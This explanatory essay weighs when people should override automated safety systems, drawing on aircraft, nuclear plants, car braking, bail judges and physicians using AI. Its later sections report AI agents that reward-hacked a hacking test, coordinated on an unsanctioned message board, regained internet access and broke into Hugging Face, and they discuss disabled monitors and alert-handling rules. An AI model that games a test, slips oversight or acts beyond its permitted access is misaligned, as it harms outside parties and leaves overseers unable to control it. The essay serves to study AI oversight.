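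Pilots could override MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, but not by pulling back on the control column, the most natural response. On earlier 737s, pulling back stopped the stabilizer from moving the nose further down. Boeing removed this cutoff for MCAS because pilots might well be pulling back when it was supposed to act. Thumb switches on the control wheel interrupted MCAS, but it could start again five seconds later. To stop it permanently, a crew had to cut power to the stabilizer motor with two switches between the seats and then adjust the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand. Boeing had not described MCAS in the manual that pilots used before the first crash.

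The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault with another crew and a third pilot riding in the cockpit. That crew overrode MCAS by using the cutoff switches to cut power to the trim motor, and landed safely. The next day's crew countered MCAS more than 20 times with the thumb switches but never cut the power. The Ethiopian crew did cut it, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. The power came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

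An override that works in principle may be of little use if pilots have to identify the fault among several alarms, remember a procedure and carry it out within a few minutes. The flight that survived may have done so because it had a third person with no other duties.

When Boeing redesigned MCAS, it limited when and how far the system can act instead of relying on pilots to override it better. MCAS now compares two angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it cannot move the stabilizer so far that pilots are unable to hold the nose up with the column. These changes reduce the harm if a crew fails to recognize a fault.

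### Time before anyone has to act

Conditions in a nuclear plant change more slowly than in an aircraft, so designers can give operators time to think. A *grace period* is the time after an accident begins during which the plant stays safe without operator action. German rules have long set this at 30 minutes for the accidents a plant's design must handle. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to stay safe in such accidents for 72 hours without operator action or outside power, using gravity and natural circulation to move the cooling water.

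During a grace period, operators do not need to act, but they can still interfere. A 30-minute grace period would not have stopped Edward Frederick from cutting the injection at Three Mile Island, because he believed he was fixing a different problem. To prevent this, some protection systems give automatic signals priority over manual commands until the protective action is complete. The American rule after the accident instead required crews to leave injection on for at least 20 minutes.

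Rules that restrict overrides should apply only to actions that remove protection. The Three Mile Island crew needed to close the block valve as soon as possible, and a ban on all manual action would have prolonged the leak.

Continued injection can also be wrong, for instance if it could crack a cold reactor vessel. A designer who gives the automatic signal priority must either be confident that the system detects these cases or provide an override based on measurements that show when one is happening.

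### Bypasses that expire, leave a record or need a second person

Plants can control bypasses for tests and repairs in several ways, each of which prevents a different mistake.

An expiry time ends a bypass that people have forgotten to remove. Some factory machines have a hold-to-run control, which lets a worker move the machine slowly with a guard open while he presses a button, then ends the bypass and stops the machine as soon as he lets go. A fixed timer suits longer repairs, but it needs a warning before it runs out, because restoring a trip halfway through a repair could shut down the plant or injure the worker.

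Recording each bypass lets managers see how often people bypass a protection, which they could not do with the air hose at Illiopolis. Frequent bypasses may mean that staff are careless, or that a valve sticks or an interlock trips for no reason. The record will not stop a bypass in progress unless someone looks at it in time.

A second person can catch a mistaken override only by checking the decision independently. Suppose each of two people misses a dangerous bypass 1 time in 10. If they judge separately, both will miss it 1 time in 100. If the second person accepts the first one's opinion half the time, both will miss it 5.5 times in 100, which halves the benefit of the second check.

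Accidents at chemical plants show how a second person's check can lose its independence. At Sterigenics, the supervisor shared the technicians' mistaken belief, and at Delaware City one operator ended up with both keys. A check works better if the second person has different information, such as the reactor pressure, or has to go and look at the equipment. It also has to be practical enough that staff don't bypass it.

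### American rules on switching off emergency braking

Uber and Volvo's arrangement switched off automatic emergency braking before the trip in Tempe, and car makers must consider whether drivers should be able to do the same. In 2024 the American vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, adopted a standard requiring the system on all new cars and light trucks. The standard, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), bars manufacturers from installing a control whose only purpose is to switch the system off.

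There are exceptions. Police vehicles may have such a control in certain cases. Manufacturers may also include settings, such as a towing mode or low-range four-wheel drive, that affect braking as a side effect. If the system detects a fault, it may reduce its performance or shut down, but it must turn on a warning light.

Volkswagen and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked NHTSA to allow an off switch for automatic braking. They listed situations where the braking could be inappropriate or dangerous, including racetracks, off-road driving, parades and support cars in cycling races. NHTSA refused, saying the rule already addressed their concerns.

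The ban prevents a driver from switching the system off after one false alarm and driving unprotected for years. Manufacturers can still let a driver cancel a single braking event, and many cars already allow this with a firm press on the accelerator. This works better than an off switch for a driver trapped on a level crossing, who needs the override for only a few seconds. But it will not help if the car brakes for no reason and a truck behind hits it before the driver can cancel the braking.

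False braking therefore matters more when drivers have no off switch. The standard includes two tests for it, but two tests cannot cover every shadow and bend in the road. The new standard does not cover heavy trucks, but false braking has been reported on them. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article for truck drivers, describes an open investigation into 18 complaints about Freightliner trucks, some of which stopped completely in a traffic lane.

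The rule does not yet bind manufacturers, most of which must comply by 1 September 2029. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the carmakers' alliance challenged the rule in court in January 2025 and that the case has been on hold since that February. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031 because current systems still struggle at high speeds and in low light. Despite its title, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces only a proposal, open to public comment for 60 days. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates called the delay unnecessary.

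NHTSA's announcement did not mention any change to the ban on off switches. The agency did ask for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops, which could affect how strict the final rule is.

### Choosing a design

Whether people should be able to override a system depends on how often it is wrong and how well they can tell. Suppose that:

- the system is right in a share *r* of the cases in which it acts
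- people override a share *a* of its right actions and a share *b* of its wrong ones
- overriding a right action causes an average harm *L*
- overriding a wrong action prevents an average harm *G*

Allowing the override then reduces harm overall if:

(1 − *r*) × *b* × *G* > *r* × *a* × *L*

For example, suppose a system is right 99 percent of the time, and operators override 80 percent of its wrong actions and 10 percent of its right ones. The override is worth having only if a wrong action does more than about 12 times as much harm as a wrongful override. If better displays and training cut wrongful overrides from 10 percent to 1 percent, that threshold falls to about 1.2 times. Helping operators recognize when the system is right can therefore matter as much as making the system more reliable.

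Nobody has measured all these quantities for most real systems, but designers can often judge which are large. The table lists the conditions that favour each design.

| Design | Better choice when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protection a person can overpower | The person has independent evidence that the system may be wrong, and has practised responding to it | A startled person can overpower a correct system |
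| Limit a person normally cannot exceed | Going past the limit is almost never useful, and the system can detect a bad sensor | False readings, or loss of the limit when sensors fail |
| Automatic action that a person can cancel | People have only seconds or may be incapacitated, and an unnecessary action does little harm | A confused person may cancel it |
| Block that needs outside approval | Exceptions are rare, and approval comes before the delay does harm | Delays in urgent cases |
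| Grace period | The automatic response can keep the plant safe while staff work out what is happening | Staff may still interfere early |
| Bypass with an expiry time, record or second person | Tests and repairs require switching the protection off | Shared mistakes, unread records and borrowed keys |
| No off switch, but single actions can be cancelled | People would otherwise leave the protection off, and false alarms are rare | An unnecessary action may do harm before anyone can cancel it |

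None of these designs works well for a system that acts within seconds on one unreliable sensor. People have too little time to override it safely, and a limit they can't override would only enforce its mistakes. The designer has to improve the sensors or restrict how much the system can do, as Boeing eventually did with MCAS.

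## What carries over to people overriding capable AI

The interlock at Illiopolis followed one rule, to keep a valve shut while reactor pressure was high. Accidents with systems like this seem to teach that people should not override them. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on huge amounts of text, can suggest a diagnosis, plan a treatment or write software. Some LLMs work as *agents*, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. People can override LLMs too, but because LLMs do so many things, they can be wrong in many more ways than an interlock can.

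### An interlock and a capable AI compared

| Point of comparison | Interlock | Capable AI | Effect on the lesson "leave the system alone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prevents one action until a condition holds | Open-ended, such as planning a patient's treatment | Weakens it, because part of an answer may be right and part wrong |
| How people know what it will do | They read the rule and test it | They sample its behaviour | Weakens it where conditions differ from the tests |
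| Failures | Mostly known, such as a stuck sensor | Many unknown until they happen | Weakens it in unusual cases |
| Goal | None beyond the rule | May differ from what its users intended | Weakens it most |
| The person overriding | May be hurried, misled or tired of false alarms | The same | Leaves it standing |
| Accuracy compared with the person's | Often higher for its one task | Higher on some tasks, lower on others | Leaves it standing where the AI is more accurate |

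In principle, engineers can find a mistake in a fixed rule by reading it, though Boeing didn't catch the one in the 737 MAX in time. With an LLM, they have to rely largely on tests. A system that makes no serious errors in 3,000 test cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, hospitals that used it a million times a year might see about 1,000 serious errors annually.

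Even this estimate depends on real cases resembling the test cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The AI found 54.1 percent of the cancers and the first human reader found 43.7 percent, though the AI gave slightly more false positives. When the researchers ran the same software at 12 sites, without affecting patients' care, the new data differed enough from the old that the threshold for flagging a mammogram needed adjusting.

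Unlike an interlock, an AI can also fail by pursuing the wrong goal. Engineers train many systems by rewarding results, and a system may learn to get the reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In July 2026, during tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many continued for days after they had the answer, on the mistaken assumption that the grading software also checked how they had found it.

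None of this makes the person a better judge. An AI's faults justify overriding it only if the person can tell which cases it gets wrong.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose an AI and a person answer the same yes-or-no questions. The AI is right 95 percent of the time, the person is right 85 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. On average, 1,000 questions turn out like this:

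| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 807.5 | 142.5 |
| **AI wrong** | 42.5 | 7.5 |

They disagree on 185 questions, and the AI is right on 142.5 of them, or 77 percent. If *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the person's, the general formula is:

AI's share of disagreements = *a* × (1 − *h*) / (*a* × (1 − *h*) + *h* × (1 − *a*))

A person who never overrides the AI gets 95 percent of answers right, one who always overrides it when they disagree gets 85 percent, and one who overrides it in a random half of the disagreements gets 90 percent.

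*Private information*, meaning relevant facts the AI doesn't have, can make a person more likely than the AI to be right when they disagree. Suppose that on 100 of the 1,000 questions the person has examined the patient and is right 99 percent of the time. On those questions the AI is right in only 16 percent of disagreements. If the person overrides the AI only on those questions, overall accuracy rises from 95 to 95.4 percent, a gain of four correct answers. But if they are still right 85 percent of the time on the other 900 questions and override the AI in half of the disagreements there too, they lose 45 correct answers. So private information helps only if the person defers to the AI when they don't have it.

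People and AI often make errors on the same cases, because a case that is hard for the person may also be hard for the AI. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an AI that gave good advice overall but did worse on complex cases. Physicians struggled with such cases too. In an experiment with 228 physicians in late 2025, those deciding without advice chose the best treatment only 47.1 percent of the time.

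Suppose the AI and the person are both wrong on 30 of the 1,000 questions instead of 7.5, with the same average accuracies. The AI is then right in 86 percent of disagreements, so overriding it is even more likely to be a mistake. But their agreement is also less reliable, because they are wrong 3.5 percent of the time when they agree, compared with 0.9 percent if their errors are independent. In a hospital, a doctor checking the AI's answers would therefore catch fewer of its mistakes.

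The harm from each possible mistake can matter more than who is usually right. Suppose a hazard is present half the time. If the AI detects no hazard but the person thinks there is one, the person has a 23 percent chance of being right. Stopping is still worthwhile if a missed hazard does more than about 4.4 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. If only 1 case in 100 involves a hazard, the person's chance of being right falls to 0.3 percent, and a missed hazard must do about 333 times as much harm to justify stopping.

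The same reasoning applies when the AI warns of a hazard and the person sees none. If a hazard is present in 1 case in 100, such a warning is right only 3.3 percent of the time, but stopping is still worthwhile if a missed hazard does more than about 31 times as much harm as a stop. So when missing a hazard would be very harmful, it is better to follow whichever of them recommends stopping.

### When a human final say helped and when it hurt

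*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The paper measured differences using Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages, expressed in standard deviations.

On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54).

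Two tasks from one of these experiments show the difference:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI | Best possible if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

The last column, calculated from the two separate accuracies, shows the result if people chose correctly in every disagreement. People got close to that limit with the birds, but with the reviews they would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust the AI.

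These experiments used much weaker systems than those of 2026, so the average of −0.23 is mostly of historical interest. The pattern may matter more now, because as AI improves, more tasks join the group in which giving people the final say reduced accuracy. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) objects that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. People might do better with practice and feedback, but many jobs provide little feedback. For example, a doctor who wrongly overrides a medication alert usually sees no harm.

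### Bail judges who override a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm gave each defendant points for factors such as age and criminal record, then recommended release or detention before trial. The judges overrode 18 percent of its recommendations, including more than half of those to detain.

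By law, the judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or face a new arrest. The researchers compared the defendants each judge released with those the algorithm would have released at the same rate, so a judge didn't count as less accurate just for being more lenient than the algorithm.

The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

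The more accurate judges overrode about as often as the others and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not tell the two groups apart by counting overrides alone. The more accurate judges seem to have used private information better. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

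Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so these results rely on estimates that use the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Without that method, the data would be consistent with any share of underperforming judges from 0 to 98 percent. The algorithm was also a simple points system that anyone could inspect, so the study shows more about the judges' overrides than about modern AI.

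### Physicians who accept or reject AI advice

Recent studies of physicians find that AI advice helps on average, but physicians have trouble recognizing bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions, saw an LLM's answers and could then revise their own. Physicians whose first answer was wrong adopted correct advice 64.3 percent of the time. When the advice was incorrect, physicians who had answered correctly resisted it 64.6 percent of the time and gave up their correct answer in the remaining third or so of cases.

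Helpful changes still outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one, partly because physicians were nearly twice as likely to switch when the advice was correct as when it was wrong, and partly because the LLM was usually right when they disagreed. Judging by these ratios, the LLM was right in roughly 70 to 75 percent of the disagreements in which one side was right, close to the figure in the hypothetical example.

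Citations made physicians more willing to switch to the LLM's answer, whether or not it was correct. With a supporting citation, they adopted correct advice 77 percent of the time, up from 34 percent, but they resisted incorrect advice only 35 percent of the time, down from 92 percent. Like the pressurizer gauge at Three Mile Island, a citation that seems to support a wrong answer gives a careful person a reason to make a mistake.

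Physicians may also defer to AI more in areas they know less well. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote treatment plans and then reviewed AI recommendations. Their adherence to medical guidelines rose from 50.5 to 70.0 percent. They left 22.1 percent of their plans unchanged in familiar primary care cases, but only 7.5 percent in specialist cases, where adherence doubled from 30.2 to 60.4 percent. One physician rightly rejected advice to start a thyroid drug before a test had confirmed the diagnosis. The sample is tiny, and better adherence to guidelines doesn't necessarily mean better outcomes for patients.

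Having a physician decide doesn't always improve on the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the physicians working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

Wrong advice can make people much less accurate when they expect it to be right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.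 The early correct suggestions may have encouraged automation complacency. The researchers planted the errors, so these figures don't measure how often real AI misleads radiologists.

A trial with real patients found less sign of this problem. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the result doesn't show that physicians caught the chatbot's mistakes. They may have ignored much of what it produced, or it may have made few errors.

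### Safeguards around an AI

A doctor who rejects an LLM's diagnosis overrides a decision, but an engineer who switches off a monitor that detects dangerous AI behaviour removes a protection, as a worker does by bypassing an interlock. The monitor may also use AI, but it has a narrower task than the AI it monitors. The lesson to leave automated safety systems alone therefore applies more directly to the monitor than to that AI.

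In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents were the hazard, and people who could stop them were a safeguard. Staff from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research independently investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

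On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, an automated monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity in the research network, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Staff traced the activity to agents in a hacking test, which were using an internal service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The activity continued and crashed the service on 4 July. After another alert the next day, OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses it had found. Testing resumed on 7 July. The agents regained internet access the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after another alert, and linked its agents to the break-in a day later.

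The June alert signalled a real danger, and the on-call staff overrode it. Briefly stopping the test might only have delayed the break-in, though, because it happened after OpenAI had rebuilt the service and resumed testing. A longer stop, or a better understanding of what the agents were doing, would probably have helped. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not know how significant this was. Before the Three Mile Island accident, warnings also failed to reach the people who needed them.

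Before the tests began, OpenAI had also disabled safeguards against hacking in order to measure the models' full abilities, and it did not run the software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company was testing its own product and already knew what to look for, but the result suggests that the missing monitor mattered more than the decision in June, because the monitor would have covered the later tests too.

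For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Like the NRC's rule after Three Mile Island, this requires evidence before people proceed without a protection. OpenAI is also working toward ending tests when nobody responds and, eventually, fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Frequent false alarms could undermine the rule by giving staff who want to finish their tests a reason to dismiss alerts quickly.

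### Keeping or limiting the human veto

OpenAI argues that AI systems must always remain under "meaningful human control". The Hugging Face break-in supports this view, because an agent with the wrong goal may keep causing harm until someone stops it. Another reason to keep a veto, from Angelova and colleagues, is that the most skilled people can improve on an algorithm by using information it lacks.

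Their study also provides the strongest argument for limiting overrides. They conclude that automating release decisions could substantially reduce missed court dates and new arrests. However, they suggest teaching judges what the best judges do and finding ways to constrain the least skilled, rather than applying the same rule to everyone. Vaccaro and colleagues propose assigning each part of a task to whichever does it better, a person or AI. Only three of the experiments they analyzed had tried this, and the average gain was too uncertain to show that it works.

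These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a veto can mean either stopping an AI or overruling its advice. Stopping an AI agent usually loses only the work it would have done. Someone who rejects its advice and does something else is substituting their own judgement, which most of the bail judges did badly. An organisation can therefore make it easy to stop an AI while requiring evidence from anyone who wants to act against its advice or switch off its safeguards. This works less well when stopping the AI is itself dangerous, for example if it is controlling an aircraft.

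European law requires both powers for some systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" AI, which includes certain systems used in hiring, policing and the courts. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person assigned to this must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
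- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure

For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions include some for law enforcement and border control.

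None of these duties applies yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date for many high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists August 2028 as the start date for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Another article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 does not require anyone to measure whether these people's overrides make decisions better or worse. Without that measurement, a court could let every judge override a risk score and never learn whose overrides improve decisions.
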